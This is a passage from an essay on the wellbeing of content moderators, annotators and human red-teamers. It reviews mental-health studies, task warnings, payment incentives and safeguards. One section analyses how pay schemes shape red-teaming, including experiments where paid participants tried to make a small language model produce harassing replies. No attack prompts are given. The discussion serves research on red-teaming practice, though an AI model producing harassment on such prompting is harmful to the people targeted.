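Studies of moderators cover longer exposure but are worse at separating cause from effect. *I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. It also studied 19 moderators around Seattle and a comparison group of 26 people there who labelled ordinary data or worked in technical support. Trained interviewers assessed both Seattle groups for mental disorders, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

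| Result | International moderators | Seattle moderators | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the questionnaire's cut-off for PTSD | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| Above the questionnaire's cut-off for depression | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current PTSD, by interview | Not assessed | 1 of 19 | 0 of 26 |
| Current mood disorder, by interview | Not assessed | 3 of 19 | 0 of 26 |
| Past major depression, by interview | Not assessed | 11 of 19 | 7 of 26 |

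PTSD appears much more common in the questionnaires than in the interviews. Five Seattle moderators scored above the cut-off, but interviewers diagnosed only one. The paper also describes moderators as eight times more likely than the comparison group to have a current mood disorder, but that ratio is based on three cases among the moderators and none among the others. The difference in past depression is larger, but nobody had assessed the moderators before they took the job. Moderating may have made them depressed, or people with a history of depression may be more likely to become moderators.

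Most of the international moderators earned $30,000 a year or less, and most of those in Seattle earned at least $90,000, but similar shares of both groups scored above the cut-offs. The groups differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of pay, but the comparison gives no reason to think that a good salary makes the material less harmful.

Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company, which makes a selection effect less of a concern. Almost a quarter reported moderate to severe distress. Those who saw distressing content daily scored 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. However, the survey asked how often moderators saw content they found distressing, so someone who was already unwell might report more exposure to the same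 posts.

Disturbing work therefore probably harms some people, but we can't tell from these studies how many. The findings also apply imperfectly to platform work. Text may be easier to bear than the videos many moderators watch, but a contributor like Ana works alone, whereas almost all the Seattle moderators worked in a team. None of the studies varied pay, so they don't show whether money leads people to underestimate the harm.

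### Work that arrives without warning

Stanford HAI's *Exploring the Complex Ethical Challenges of Data Annotation* (2024) describes a student project led by Zach Robertson. Turkopticon, an organisation run by workers on Mechanical Turk, told the students about a worker who unexpectedly had to classify images of suicide, without guidance or informed consent. The account is third-hand and doesn't mention the worker's pay.

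A worker who agrees to sort pictures hasn't consented to look at images of suicides, whether the job pays $3 or $60 an hour.

For *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 people who design crowdsourcing tasks involving sensitive material. Sixteen worked in industry and seven in academia. Most had set tasks involving hate speech, and nine had asked workers to write prompts that might make a model misbehave.

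These designers mostly judged the danger by intuition. One assumed that crowd workers, as internet users, were already accustomed to disturbing content. Another agreed with the research team on limits for different kinds of content. A third considered whether enough of the material was negative to need a warning.

Their warnings varied just as much. One designer listed keywords such as "toxicity", and another mentioned "sensitive or controversial material" without saying what it was. Others named hate speech or warned that the task might cause fear and depression.

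The designers had no common standard, and few faced consequences for a poor warning. One worked for a company whose guidelines nobody enforced, and another reused a supervisor's template unchanged. Ethics boards had exempted all the academics' studies from the stricter rules. Some designers also feared that detailed warnings would put workers off or influence their answers.

That second fear has some indirect support. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) asked 104 people to rate the harmfulness of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Some of them first read a short story on the topic and talked to a chatbot about their own experience. This group's average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others. A one-line warning would probably have a smaller effect than a conversation about one's life. Leaving out the warning can also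 damage the data. One designer in *Locating Risk* received more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly. A designer who is worried about bias could tell workers what a batch contains without saying which items contain it.

A worker who comes across disturbing material halfway through a task may have to give up her payment to avoid the rest of it. One designer told workers that leaving early would not count against them, but they would still lose their payment. A worker may also fear that leaving will lower her rating on the platform.

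Designers may never learn why someone left a task. On one platform, people who left early never saw the feedback form, so the designer was least likely to hear from the people the task had upset most. Another designer learned why a worker had left only because he wrote that the content had given him PTSD.

### Paying by the hour, the attempt or the success

The form of payment can affect how much disturbing material red-teamers see and which faults they report. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found incentives ranging from fixed payments and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. They did not compare the effects of these incentives, so the following comparison is an inference from what each form of payment rewards.

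Suppose an attempt takes t hours and has a probability p of exposing a fault. A red-teamer's average hourly earnings are then

- w, if the platform pays an hourly wage of w
- a / t, if it pays a for each attempt
- s × p / t, if it pays s for each success.

| Payment | What it rewards | What the data will probably over-represent |
|---|---|---|
| By the hour | Persistence, or at least staying logged in | Faults that take patience to find, or familiar ones if people lose interest |
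| By the attempt | Volume | Superficial attempts, whose failures make the model look safer than it is |
| By the success | Quick, reliable results | Faults that are easy to repeat, and doubtful cases reported as faults |

Suppose a red-teamer is paid $10 per success and can either reproduce a known fault in five minutes with a 90% chance of success, or spend two hours looking for a new one with a 20% chance. Repeating the known fault earns an average of $108 an hour, while looking for a new one earns $1. The developer may receive dozens of reports of the same fault and mistake it for the model's main weakness.

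The developer could instead pay $150, but only for new faults. Red-teamers would then earn an average of $15 an hour, but a third of them would still have earned nothing after five attempts, or ten hours of work. As with the two-hour tasks on Outlier, the unpaid time would make it hard for them to stop. An hourly wage removes this pressure but doesn't reward discovery. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) warns that red-teamers may get bored and stop looking for new attacks.

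Repetition has causes other than payment. Kim and colleagues paid a fixed $38 for the whole session, and participants still reused whatever had worked. One person took the same general approach in five of her eight attempts. Feffer and colleagues point out that instructions also restrict what people look for.

*Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming* (Rehse, Valet and Walter, 2025) reports two experiments on whether a bonus for novelty reduces repetition. In these experiments, 1,075 people on Prolific tried to make a small language model produce harassing replies. All had said they were willing to see upsetting content, and they received a base payment and a bonus. In the control group, the bonus was proportional to a harassment score between 0 and 1. In the other group, the researchers multiplied the harassment score by a novelty score, which measured how much a reply differed from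 those the group had already obtained. In the first experiment, a reply with a harassment score of 0.8 and a novelty score of 0.3 earned 80% of the full bonus in the control group but only 24% in the novelty group.

Walter (2026) reports in *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* that the novelty bonus backfired. The novelty group did worse on the product of the two scores, which was what its bonus rewarded. Its replies were less harassing and, overall, no more novel. In the second experiment, the novelty score ran from 1 to 2, so it could raise the bonus but not lower it, and the novelty group still did worse. Lower pay is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

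When the researchers counted only replies above a minimum level of harassment, those from the novelty group were more novel at most of the levels tested. That group's bonus seems to have led people to try new areas where many of them couldn't make the model misbehave. Walter concludes that choosing skilled red-teamers and setting a minimum standard matter more than the design of the bonus. But both groups' bonuses depended on success, so the experiments don't show whether people paid by the hour would have found a wider range of faults.

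### Which safeguards help

*Worker Discretion Advised* (Qian, Suh and colleagues, 2025) draws on separate discussions of possible safeguards with 15 task designers, 11 workers and three platform representatives. The workers wanted specific warnings, the freedom to stop and more pay for harmful tasks, while the designers wanted enough participants and finished tasks. One designer feared that most workers would use a filter that hid sensitive tasks. If so, many people may be doing this work only because they have no easy way to avoid it. But some workers didn't want a filter because it would leave them fewer jobs to choose from.

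Consent requires specific warnings, but they mainly protect the people who decline after reading them. Kim's participants knew what kind of prejudice they would see, and their distress still rose.

Screening can keep out people at particular risk. Kim and colleagues turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. The clearest way high pay could do harm here is by undermining this safeguard. If Ana would lose a job at $60 an hour by answering honestly, she has a reason to hide her history, much as some people lied about their vaccinations for $5. A platform could remove most of the temptation to lie by offering harmless work at similar pay to anyone who fails the screening.

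**Paid withdrawal** lets workers stop and still be paid if the material is worse than the warning suggested. Kim and colleagues promised full payment to anyone who stopped early, and only one of the 20 participants did, ten minutes before the end. Anonymous workers might take advantage of such a promise more often than people on a video call with a researcher. Paying only for the time worked, as McKee suggests, would reduce that risk.

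Exposure limits are sensible, but nobody knows where to set them. Spence and DeMarco found more distress among moderators with daily exposure, whereas Gauthier and colleagues found that hours of exposure per day did not significantly predict symptoms. These findings are compatible because most of Gauthier's moderators spent about four hours a day or less on distressing material, so their exposure varied little. For hourly workers, a limit also reduces pay unless the platform offers other work.

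**Counselling** has mixed results. In Spence and DeMarco's survey, moderators who used their company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, which comes from exposure to other people's suffering, but not significantly less general distress. Moderators who worried about confidentiality were more distressed. A contractor who could lose her account without explanation has more reason to worry about it, so the counsellor should not report to the platform.

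**Independent review** can make sure that the other safeguards are in place, but it doesn't make the work harmless. Kim's study had ethics board approval, help from a counselling psychologist and all the protections described above, including free counselling, yet a quarter of the participants still reacted badly. None of these studies compares reviewed tasks with unreviewed ones. But Emanuel's defence of high pay depends on independent review, and a reviewer who had asked to see a sample of the images would at least have known that workers needed a warning about suicide.
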